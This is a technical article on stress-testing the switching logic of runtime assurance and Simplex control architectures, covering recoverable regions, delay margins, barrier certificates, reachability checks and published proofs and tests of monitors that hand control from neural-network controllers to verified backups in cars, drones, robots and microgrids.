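# Stress-testing the switching logic of runtime assurance and Simplex architectures

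## How runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture work

Runtime assurance is a way of building a control system so that an unverified controller can run a vehicle, a robot or an industrial plant. A monitor checks the system as it operates and overrides the unverified controller when its commands would lead to harm. The best-known form, the Simplex architecture, does this by switching control completely to a simpler controller that engineers trust. Today the unverified controller is often a neural network, but the same design can also guard against a faulty software update or a human error. F-16 fighters have carried a version since 2014 that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

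The design appeals to engineers because verification is expensive and, for learned systems, often infeasible. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a rate of about one per billion flight hours. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that the complexity of neural-network controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. With runtime assurance, engineers instead verify the monitor and the trusted backup. That proof does not get harder as the unverified controller grows, and developers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

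### The parts

A Simplex system has four parts. The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical process. The learned controller drives the plant in normal operation and performs well, but has no safety guarantee. The backup controller is simple enough to analyse and only has to keep the plant safe. The switching monitor checks the system at regular intervals and selects which controller acts on the plant. The time between checks is called the decision period.

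In the literature, the learned controller is also called the advanced, complex or high-performance controller. The backup is also called the baseline, safety or high-assurance controller, and the monitor is also called the decision module.

The two controllers can have different capabilities. A delivery robot's learned controller may be able to weave through pedestrians, while its backup can only steer back to a planned path. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller has the skill but depends on the monitor for authority to move the plant.

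### The safe set and the recoverable region

The safe set contains every plant state that satisfies the safety requirement. For example, suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second towards a fixed obstacle d metres away. The requirement is that the car does not hit the obstacle, so the safe set contains every state with d ≥ 0, whatever the speed.

That set is no use as a switching rule. A car 20 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but even if the backup brakes at b = 6 m/s², the car still hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on an early Simplex article, similarly points out that braking just before the wall cannot prevent a collision.

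The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the recoverable region: the states from which the backup controller keeps the plant in the safe set from then on. For the car this takes one line of mechanics. Braking from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) before it stops. The recoverable region is every state in which

d ≥ v²/(2b).

The car needs 8.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, 33.3 m from 20 m/s, and 75 m from 30 m/s. The region is smaller than the safe set because the car has momentum and its braking force is limited. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the same braking distance to define the region for a ground rover.

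The recovery margin is the distance from the current state to the edge of the recoverable region. For the car, the margin in metres of gap is d − v²/(2b). A car travelling at 20 m/s has a margin of 2.7 m when it is 36 m away. At the same speed but 20 m away, its margin is −13.3 m. A negative margin means the backup can no longer prevent the collision.

The recoverable region belongs to a particular backup on a particular plant. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s doubles to 66.7 m, and every gap between 33.3 m and 66.7 m drops out of the region. A backup that could also steer around the obstacle would have a larger region. The outer limit is what control theorists call the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one possible sequence of commands avoids harm forever. A real backup usually covers only part of it. (Readers who go to the literature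 should know that Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for the recoverable region.)

Most plants have no one-line formula for the region, so engineers use one of two methods. They can compute the region in advance and store it, often as an ellipsoid defined by a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as long as the backup is in control and so keeps the state inside the ellipsoid. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup while the system runs and accept a state if the simulated path stays in the safe set and ends somewhere known to be safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.

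The second method uses a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the monitor predicts before it decides. The condition required at the end of the predicted path matters as much as the path itself. Suppose the monitor simulates 2 seconds of braking for a car that is 30 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. The car covers 28 m in that time without hitting anything, but it is still moving at 8 m/s and can't stop in the remaining 2 m at the same braking rate.

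### One decision cycle

Hobbs and colleagues give the basic algorithm, which runs once per decision period. The monitor reads the plant's state and the learned controller's latest command, then predicts the state the plant would reach one period later under that command. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable region, the monitor passes the command through unaltered. Otherwise, it discards the command and the backup controller acts.

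The monitor's decision depends on the proposed command as well as the car's current state. Suppose the decision period is 0.1 s and the car is 36 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s. If the learned controller commands the car to hold its speed, the gap after one period will be 34 m. The car would then need 33.3 m to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller instead commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would end the period at 20.3 m/s with a gap of just under 34 m and a stopping distance of 34.3 m, so the monitor rejects the command.

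One period later the car is at 34 m and the learned controller again commands a steady 20 m/s. The predicted gap is 32 m, which is too short to stop in, so control passes to the backup (the forward switch). The backup brakes from 34 m and the car stops with 0.7 m to spare.

The prediction step prevents a collision here. A monitor that tested only the present state would classify 34 m as safe, wait one period, and brake from 32 m, so the car would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. Designers who test only the present state compensate by shrinking the region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common technique of moving the boundary inward by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. For this car, the margin is about 2 m at a steady 20 m/s, and more if the learned controller can accelerate.

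A more cautious monitor ignores the command and allows for anything the learned controller might do before the next check. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives two conditions for this test: every state the plant could reach during the decision period must be safe, and every state it could reach at the end of the period must be recoverable. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², this monitor hands over to the backup at 36 m even when the learned controller is only holding speed. This caution causes more nuisance activations, which are handovers that safety did not require.

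The monitor can determine whether the plant would still be recoverable after a command, but none of these tests establishes that the command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that this may be impossible to tell for a physical system. If the plant would still be recoverable, the monitor gives the command "the benefit of doubt".

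The check can be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) ran a Simplex system on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path, with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. They computed the recoverable regions in advance, and the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period.

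### Handing control back

After the danger passes, the monitor normally returns control of the plant to the learned controller. This return switch needs its own rule. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the handover clears. A latched monitor keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met: a fixed time has passed, the plant has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has looked at the problem and released the latch.

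Unlatched return can cause chattering, which is rapid repeated switching between the two controllers. The backup moves the plant just inside the boundary, and the learned controller pushes it out again. Jäger and colleagues guard against this with hysteresis, making the threshold for return stricter than the edge of the region. Their robot's backup stays in control until a Lyapunov function has dropped to a set fraction of its value at the edge of an inner, proven-stable region.

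While the car brakes at exactly 6 m/s², its gap to the obstacle and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the recovery margin stays at 0.7 m until the car stops. A stricter threshold that requires a 5 m margin before the car can resume driving will therefore leave it parked until someone moves the obstacle.

### From software upgrades to neural networks

Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s so that factories and defence systems could replace control software without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from a flaw in the usual safeguard of running identical copies and taking a majority vote. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, but upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new version has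 a bug.

Their alternative was to pair components that produce different outputs but meet the same basic requirements, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audiences to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran, and the bugs could not degrade the control.

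*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) turned the method into a general principle. Sha models reliability as falling exponentially with a program's complexity and rising with the effort put into it. Under this model, putting a fixed amount of effort into one version is nearly always more reliable than dividing it among three independently written versions and taking a vote. A small, dependable core that guarantees the critical functions does better. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which flies on a sophisticated new controller but should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

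According to Foo's summary, the 2001 article already named neural networks as a possible part of the high-performance side. They have since become the main reason to build such systems. Phan and colleagues argued in 2017 that runtime assurance matters more as controllers adopt unverified machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the old argument against copies to machine learning, where duplicates tend to fail together because learned components commonly share design-level faults.

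A runtime assurance system can also override the learned controller by blending or filtering its commands. A blending design adds (1 − σ) times the learned controller's command to σ times the backup's, and raises σ smoothly from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats classic Simplex as the special case in which σ jumps straight from 0 to 1. A filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the learned controller's, so a car might brake earlier and more gently than it would under Simplex. Both methods avoid the abrupt change of a full handover. But the two controllers in a blend can work against each other, which makes safety hard to prove, and a filter's optimisation may not finish in time. Researchers also disagree about whether filters prevent chattering.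 Hobbs and colleagues credit filters with eliminating it, while Jäger and colleagues list it among their faults, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off.

### The promise, and three ways to break it

The design is meant to keep the plant safe whatever the learned controller does. The argument is by induction, starting with the plant in the recoverable region. In each period, either the monitor has confirmed that the learned controller's command will keep the plant in that region, or the backup acts, which by definition keeps it there. The plant therefore never leaves the region. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it would hold even if the controller issued random commands.

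*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup both execute correctly in every control cycle. The prediction also has to match the real plant, and the region has to be correct. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers have to write a new switching rule for each use, so there is no standard off-the-shelf monitor.

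Switching can go wrong in three main ways. One is a late switch, which hands control to the backup after the plant has left the recoverable region. The backup then behaves as designed, but from a state its designers' proof did not cover. The car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in one decision period, so switching one period late means braking at 32 m instead of 34 m.

Another failure occurs when the monitor switches at the point it calculated, but the backup still cannot recover the plant. This can happen because the designers assumed 6 m/s² of braking and a wet road allows less, or because the region they computed as recoverable includes states from which the real backup fails.

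The last is a harmful exchange of control, in which the switch itself causes the damage. One example is chattering, which wears actuators and causes abrupt motion. Another is switching back to a learned controller that is not ready to resume. Sha and colleagues foresaw a version of this second problem in 1995, noting that a controller that comes online without information about the plant's recent state may behave erratically at first. Their upgrade procedure therefore ran the new controller on live data with its output disconnected until that output settled, and only then let it control the plant.

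## What a proof of the switching logic assumes

The safety proof for a Simplex system uses induction, with one step per decision period. At each check, the monitor either confirms that the plant will stay in the recoverable region until the next check or switches control to the backup, which keeps the plant in that region.

The induction is only as good as five premises about the physical system and its computers:

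1. The backup keeps the plant safe from every state in the claimed region, including states at the very edge.
2. The plant model bounds the real plant, so no gust or patch of ice carries it further in one period than the model allows.
3. The monitor sees the true state. If a sensor overstates the gap to an obstacle by 2 m, a car moving at 20 m/s switches a full 0.1 s late.
4. The monitor decides, and the backup's first command reaches the actuators, within the time the proof allots.
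5. The handover itself does no harm, for example by jolting the plant or starting the backup from stale data.

### The two-period rule in SOTER

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned several of these premises into explicit conditions for a safety theorem. SOTER is a programming framework for robots whose compiler generates the switching monitor. The programmer supplies the two controllers, a decision period Δ and tests based on two sets of states: φ_safe, and a stricter set φ_safer inside it. Once per period, the monitor applies this rule:

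- If the learned controller is in charge and any sequence of commands could take the plant out of φ_safe within 2Δ, switch to the backup.
- If the backup is in charge and the plant is in φ_safer, return control to the learned controller.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The first test covers every command the learned controller could issue, so the programmer only has to know the range of those commands and can treat the controller as a black box.

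The theorem applies if the module meets four conditions. Both controllers must run at least once per Δ and drive the same outputs. From any state in φ_safe, the backup must keep the plant in φ_safe forever. From any state in φ_safer, the plant must stay in φ_safe for 2Δ under any commands. Finally, the backup must always bring the plant into φ_safer eventually and hold it there for at least Δ. This last condition ensures that the learned controller gets control back, and safety does not depend on it.

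Under these conditions, a plant that starts in φ_safe with the backup in charge never leaves φ_safe. The proof shows that if two properties hold at one check, they also hold at the next: when the backup is in charge, the plant is in φ_safe, and when the learned controller is in charge, no commands could take the plant out of φ_safe within the next Δ.

The monitor looks two periods ahead to cover two delays. Its next check may be one period away, and the backup, which runs on its own timer, may take up to another period to issue its first command.

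The car from the previous section shows the difference. Let φ_safe be its recoverable region with 6 m/s² of braking. Suppose the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and Δ is 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, a monitor that looked only one period ahead would let the learned controller continue at a gap of 36.4 m. If the car then accelerates, it reaches the next check at 20.3 m/s with 34.4 m left, just enough to stop, and the monitor switches. But if the backup's timer fires 0.1 s later, the car is moving at 20.6 m/s with 32.3 m left, and it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Under the two-period rule, the monitor switches at any gap below 39.4 m, which covers both delays.

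For the return switch, Desai and colleagues used the largest φ_safer that the conditions allow. This gives the car a recovery margin of 6.1 m at 20 m/s but only 0.1 m at a standstill, so the rule can return a stopped car to the learned controller when a fixed 5 m threshold would keep it stopped. The theorem guarantees the learned controller only one period of control after each return, so chattering remains possible.

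The protection reduces speed. In one test, a drone took 10 seconds to fly a short course under the unverified controller alone, a third-party autopilot that was optimised for speed but could collide with obstacles. It took 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds under the backup alone.

The choice of φ_safe is easy to get wrong. In SOTER's battery module, for example, the stated φ_safe is any charge above zero. But a drone high in the air with almost no charge cannot land before the battery dies, so the backup cannot keep the drone in that set. Desai and colleagues' switching test avoids this problem in practice by reserving enough charge to land from the drone's maximum height, plus the most that any commands could use in 2Δ.

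### A proof for any Simplex system

SOTER's theorem has a pen-and-paper proof. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, NASA Langley Research Center, 2024) proves a general rule for Simplex systems in PVS, a computer theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. The paper describes the system as a hybrid program, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. The monitor samples the plant at least once every τ seconds. The learned controller may continue while a switching condition M holds, and the backup takes over when M is false at a sample.

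The rule says that a safety property S holds at all times if the engineer can choose a handover condition G and prove three things about the particular system:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
2. From any safe state, S stays true while the learned controller runs under the monitor, and if M fails, G holds.
3. From any state where G holds, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

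G corresponds to the recoverable region. The general rule provides only the induction, so the engineer still has to supply every fact about the plant and the backup.

Slagel and colleagues illustrate the rule with automatic braking. A vehicle starts at rest and must travel no further than a distance L, which keeps it short of a wall. The learned controller may choose any positive acceleration up to A, and the backup brakes at A. At full acceleration, the vehicle passes the halfway point at a speed of √(AL) and then needs exactly the remaining L/2 to brake to a stop. G therefore requires the vehicle to have travelled no further than L/2 and to be moving no faster than √(AL).

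The proof uses a maximum sampling interval of τ = √(L/A), which is the time the vehicle needs to cover half of L at full acceleration. If L is 96 m and A is 6 m/s², that is 4 seconds. If the monitor took its first sample after 5 seconds, the vehicle could already be at 75 m, moving at 30 m/s, and it would need another 75 m to stop with only 21 m left. Slagel and colleagues report that working through the proof was crucial to discovering the limit on τ.

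The example also shows what such a proof assumes. In the hybrid program, the monitor reads the exact position and speed, the backup acts at the instant a sample shows that M is false, and the brakes deliver exactly A. In a real car, a noisy sensor, a slow processor or a wet road would each violate one of these assumptions.

A follow-up paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), adds rules for the return switch and applies the framework to three drone tasks. In one task, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. In the model, the aircraft flies straight ahead, so the proof does not apply if the aircraft swerves to the same side as the drone. One of the new rules establishes that some run of the system gets back to a state where the learned controller may resume. This is weaker than SOTER's requirement that the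 backup always gets the system back to such a state.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Two documents turn these premises into engineering requirements for aircraft. The standards body ASTM International issued F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for drones. Designers who follow it must work out the system's coverage, meaning the operating points at which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe, and may use the system only at those points. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explains that designers must fill any gap in coverage with a new monitor or backup, or forbid operation there. It adds that the monitor and backup need the same level of assurance that the learned controller's job calls for, even if that is aviation's highest level.

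The ASTM standard has mandatory requirements that relate to most of the premises. Designers must check sensor data before the monitor uses it, quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and ensure that handovers cause no adverse transients. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they prevent chattering, set safety margins and keep false alarms to an acceptable rate.

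The standard is much less specific about testing. It recommends "appropriate design, test, and validation activities" and excludes hardware-software integration from its scope. The 2017 edition said manufacturers "shall show" that the system responds and recovers within acceptable times. The 2021 edition requires designers to "quantify and address" the effects of timing, which they could do largely by analysis.

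*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) presents preliminary NASA recommendations intended to inform regulators. Engineers should verify that the backup is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. The monitor must invoke the backup in time, and a condition that makes the learned controller fail must not also disable the monitor or the backup. Engineers should also verify that the operating conditions they assumed during design match actual use. A theorem prover cannot verify this match, because it depends on where and how people fly the aircraft.

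The two documents differ on how much assurance the learned controller needs. The ASTM standard presents runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance of that controller, but warns designers against using it to compensate for a poor controller. Brat and Pai keep the conventional obligations as a second layer of defence, which loses some of the savings that make the architecture attractive.

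### Does a verified switch still need stress tests?

There is a serious case that switching logic with a proof doesn't need stress-testing. The proof covers every command the learned controller could issue from every state in the region, while a test campaign covers a finite number of runs. Slagel and colleagues argue that inspection, simulation and testing are "lacking in either rigor or feasibility" for systems whose correct operation is essential to safety. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once per billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

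Testing the learned controller for bad behaviour can also look redundant, because the architecture is supposed to make that behaviour harmless. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but a runtime assurance architecture, ideally one verified with formal methods, prevents this from affecting safety. On this view, a crash in testing would mean that the proof contained a mistake, and the remedy would be to check it again.

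Desai and colleagues tested SOTER by flying a simulated drone for 104 hours over about 1,500 km, sending it to random points in a model city. They counted 109 cases in which a backup took over and avoided a potential failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time it crashed, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer did not run it in time for the drone to recover.

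These crashes do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the backup runs at least once per decision period. The software used ordinary operating-system timers, which did not guarantee this, so rechecking the proof would not have revealed the problem. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, would prevent the crashes.

A hundred hours of flight was more than enough to show that a premise was false, though it could never show that failures are as rare as one per billion hours. A verified switch therefore needs stress tests that target the premises. Flying the learned controller on routine missions tests them inefficiently, because the plant spends little time near the edge of the region, where errors in the premises matter most.

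| Premise | In SOTER | In NASA's braking example | A test that probes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup recovers from the whole region | A condition on the backup, which the programmer must establish | The third proof obligation | Start the backup at the edge of the region |
| The model bounds the real plant | Built into the calculation of reachable states | Acceleration at most A, braking at exactly A | Vary the load, grip and wind |
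| The monitor sees the true state | Assumes trusted estimates within known bounds | Exact position and speed | Add sensor errors and delays |
| The backup acts in time | Both controllers run at least once per Δ | Samples at most τ apart, then an instant handover | Overload the processor and delay messages |
| The handover does no harm | Both controllers drive the same outputs | The motion model has no switching transient | Force switches in the middle of a manoeuvre |

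Passing such tests gives evidence for the premises that the proof assumes, but it does not prove them, since an untested combination of wind and load might still violate one.

Test results can also help set the switching rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, proposes this for thresholds that engineers cannot derive from a formal specification alone, such as how uncertain a perception system may become before the backup takes over. Engineers would test the system around its known failures and near its verified boundaries, and measure how uncertainty, timing margins and distance to the boundary change as its behaviour becomes unsafe. They would set the monitor's thresholds from those measurements. If a test exposed a false assumption, they would also revise the formal model. The agenda states that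 thresholds found this way are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

If tests suggest that the backup should take over earlier than the proven threshold, engineers who combine proof and testing can move the threshold and keep the safety proof, because the backup can recover from anywhere in the region. The change will cause more nuisance activations. If tests suggest that the backup could safely take over later, the existing proof doesn't cover that change, and the engineers need either a new proof or a reason to trust the tests alone.

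## Switches that come too late

A switch is late if the plant has already left the recoverable region when the backup's first command takes effect. The latest safe switching time is the last moment when the backup can take over and still keep the plant in the safe set. For a car approaching an obstacle at a steady 20 m/s, whose brakes can slow it at 6 m/s², that moment comes when the gap is 33.3 m. The brakes must start to act by then, so the monitor has to decide earlier.

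A timely switch can also end in a collision if the backup is weaker than its designers assumed. If the brakes start to act 35 m from the obstacle, but the road is wet and the car slows at only 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 13.8 m/s. A car that switches late on a dry road, so that its brakes start to act at 25 m, hits it at 10 m/s. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the car was still inside the region the backup's designers claimed when the backup took effect. The first car was, at 35 m, but the second had already left the region by 25 m.

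Repeating the test with an earlier switch does not distinguish a late switch from a weak backup, because braking from 70 m would prevent both collisions. But the two faults need different repairs: an earlier trigger or a faster response for a late switch, and a corrected region or better brakes for a weak backup.

### The margin for delay

Three delays separate a dangerous state from the backup's response. The plant can cross the switching threshold just after a check, so up to one decision period passes before the next check. The monitor then needs time to read its sensors and compute, and the actuators need time to respond. The learned controller stays in control throughout, and designers must assume it issues the worst command it can.

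For the car, let D be the total delay and a the greatest acceleration the learned controller can command. During the delay the car covers vD + ½aD² and reaches a speed of v + aD, from which it still has to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger while

d ≥ vD + ½aD² + (v + aD)²/(2b).

Suppose the decision period is 0.1 s, the computation takes 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, so the total delay D is 0.4 s. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s, the car covers 8.16 m during the delay and reaches 20.8 m/s. It then needs 36.05 m to stop, so the monitor has to trigger 44.2 m from the obstacle. If the monitor triggers at 33.3 m, the stopping distance from 20 m/s with no delay, only 25.2 m is left for braking and the car hits the obstacle at about 11.4 m/s.

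The extra distance simplifies to (1 + a/b)(vD + ½aD²). The factor 1 + a/b appears because acceleration both uses up the gap faster and lengthens the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, each 0.1 s of delay adds about 2.7 m.

| Total delay | Gap at which the monitor must trigger | Impact speed if it triggers at 33.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 36.0 m | 5.7 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 38.7 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 44.2 m | 11.4 m/s |
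| 0.8 s | 55.5 m | 16.3 m/s |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall in stopping distance, so even small timing errors are dangerous. Halving the delay from 0.4 s to 0.2 s reduces the impact speed by only 30%.

SOTER's two-period rule amounts to setting D to two decision periods, so slow brakes would need an allowance of their own.

### Barrier certificates

Few plants have a formula as short as the car's. One general substitute is a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and, once positive, stays positive under the backup. Every state with h above zero is then recoverable, so the monitor only has to check h. The car's recovery margin works in much the same way, since it is negative once the car has hit the obstacle and full braking stops it from shrinking.

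*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives a switching condition from such a function automatically. At each step, the monitor estimates the value h would have one control period later if the learned controller's proposed command were applied. It uses a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value of h and its rates of change. It then subtracts λ, an upper bound on the extrapolation error, and switches if the result is zero or less. For the example car, extrapolating the margin over 0.1 s from its current rate of change alone would give an error of 1.3 cm.

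The bound λ holds only while the plant stays within fixed operating limits. The monitor therefore also switches whenever the state could cross one of those limits within the period.

Damare and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a solar inverter had to keep its voltage within 3% of 0.48 kV. The learned controller, a neural network, was good enough that the monitor never switched in the runs comparing its performance with the backup's. Those runs gave no information about the switch, so they ran a separate test with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 control periods on average, while the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2.

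That lead of 2.8 periods, or about 9 ms, is good evidence that the condition is not too cautious, but weaker evidence that the switch leaves enough time for delays. The system must switch before the plant leaves the recoverable region, which can happen before the voltage reaches its limit, so the time to spare was at most 9 ms.

This kind of condition can switch too late because λ covers only the extrapolation error. It includes no margin for a delay longer than the proof allows or a plant that moves faster than the model. The microgrid had both problems to a small degree. The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and its commands took 4.34 ms to come back, longer than the 3.2 ms control period, so every command arrived one period late. The monitor and the backup ran inside the power simulator, so the switch did not wait for that connection. If the backup had used it too, the extra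 period would have taken up over a third of the lead. The model that Damare and colleagues used to derive the condition also differed from the simulator by up to 0.0004 kV, about a sixth of the 0.0023 kV between the average switching voltage and the limit.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* keeps the certificate but replaces the extrapolation with a computation of the states the plant could reach within one decision period under the learned controller. Its monitor switches if any of those states might be unrecoverable. The paper applies this to a water-tank pump and to a car that must obey a stop sign.

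### Reachable sets and deadlines

A reachable set contains every state the plant could reach within a given time, allowing for uncertainty about its starting state and dynamics. Engineers long computed these sets at design time because the calculation was slow. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined design-time analysis with a calculation that runs while the plant operates. On an inverted pendulum, this more than doubled the region from which recovery could be verified, so the monitor could safely let the learned controller run for longer. The calculation also ran on small embedded processors, but the monitor must finish this substantial computation before each decision.

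*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 ms, the monitor assumed the learned controller's latest command would stay fixed for 1 second and enclosed the car's possible paths in a chain of boxes. It switched if any box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. Large boxes cause false alarms, so the monitor repeated the calculation with smaller time steps for as long as its 25 ms limit allowed.

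The software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee deadlines. On a laptop, 2.6% to 2.8% of the checks overran the budget. On the car's computer, at most 0.03% did, but the slowest check in each one-minute run at 1 m/s averaged 31.6 ms, with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms. With that much spread, at least one check probably took close to the full 50 ms.

Designers who want to include computation time in D need a guaranteed upper limit on it, which the slowest time observed in testing does not provide. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents a version of the algorithm that has such a limit. Its smallest guaranteed time on one microcontroller was 32.9 ms, which would add about 0.9 m to the example car's switching distance.

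Another solution is to make a missed deadline harmless. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022), runtime checks replace the design-time proof that the backup is safe. Jäger and colleagues explain that if a check doesn't finish in time, the system falls back on a stored sequence of commands already known to be safe.

A check that finishes on time can still lead to a late switch if it tests for the wrong thing. Musau and colleagues' monitor tests whether the learned controller's command leads to a collision within the next second, but not whether the backup could still prevent one afterwards. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this flaw with a plant that has three states: a start, a middle state and a crash. The backup can hold the plant at the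 start indefinitely, but from the middle state both controllers lead to the crash. A monitor that predicts one step ahead lets the learned controller move to the middle state, because the plant hasn't crashed yet. A longer prediction horizon doesn't fix this in general, because the path from the middle state to the crash could be longer still.

The example car has the same problem. A monitor that predicts 1 second ahead at a steady 20 m/s detects the collision when the gap is 20 m, 13.3 m too late. This car would need a horizon of at least 1.67 s, plus an allowance for delays. Musau and colleagues based their 1-second horizon on the time the small car took to stop at speeds below 1.5 m/s.

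Their simulated races still had collisions. In the setting with fewer opponents, when the track had obstacles and a neural network steered at 1.5 m/s, the car crashed in all five runs without the monitor and in four of five with it. A much longer horizon stopped the collisions, but the backup controlled the car much more often.

Late switching probably does not explain all of these crashes. The backup was an unverified gap-following controller limited to 0.3 m/s. A faster version of the same controller, driving at 0.5 m/s in the setting with fewer opponents, never crashed on its own but crashed in every run once Musau and colleagues added the monitor and the backup. A longer horizon helps whether the problem is a late switch or a weak backup, because switching earlier also gives a weak backup more room.

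In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan instead compute the states that two drones could reach with their backup in control. They require all of these states to lie inside a known safe region at some point within the prediction horizon. The calculation takes under 5 ms for a model with eight state variables. They use this test in a filter that adjusts commands, but a Simplex monitor could use it to check directly whether the backup can still recover.

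### One predicted path

The prediction that needs the least computation is a simulation of a single path. Jäger and colleagues use one on their wheeled robot, which must stay within 1 m of its route. The monitor simulates the learned controller's command for a set number of 50 ms steps, then looks up whether the resulting state lies in a precomputed recoverable region. The prediction has no allowance for error, so the switch is late whenever the real robot drifts further than the simulated one.

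The two backups tested were the same path-following controller with different settings. Backup A drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states. Backup B drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster on average. In a combined mode, the monitor could start a recovery with A and switch to B once the predicted state was inside B's region.

Jäger and colleagues first tested the monitor with the same equations of motion they had used to compute the regions. They ran four sets of 1,000 simulations on random routes: one for each backup and two for the combined mode. In place of a learned controller they used a copy of the backup, and in every run they reversed the copy's steering for 3 seconds. Predicting one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs, though the largest deviation was 0.98 m. The robot was never more than 0.71 m from its route when the monitor switched, so it could drift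 a good deal further before the backup turned it around.

They then repeated the test on circular routes in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with wheel slip, sensor noise and satellite position updates only once per second. They also ran the physical robot on circles of three different curvatures. One-step prediction failed in both settings.

| Prediction horizon | Worst deviation in Gazebo (A / B) | Worst deviation on the robot (A / B / combined) | Violations on the robot |
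|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 1.94 / 3.28 m | 11.44 / 9.46 / 10.82 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.09 / 1.22 m | 1.69 / 2.31 / 1.96 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.70 / 0.81 m | 0.94 / 0.94 / 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 / 0.46 m | 0.57 / 0.68 / 0.58 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The 4,000 clean runs confirmed that the switching logic was consistent with its own model, but they could not show that the model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. Jäger and colleagues want to add these to the design-time analysis. Until then, the longer horizon acts as a margin for everything the model omits, and only testing can determine its length. Gazebo gave a good first estimate of that length. With a ten-step horizon, both backups stayed within the limit in Gazebo, and each did so on the robot when used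 alone. But the robot strayed much farther with a one-step prediction than it had in Gazebo.

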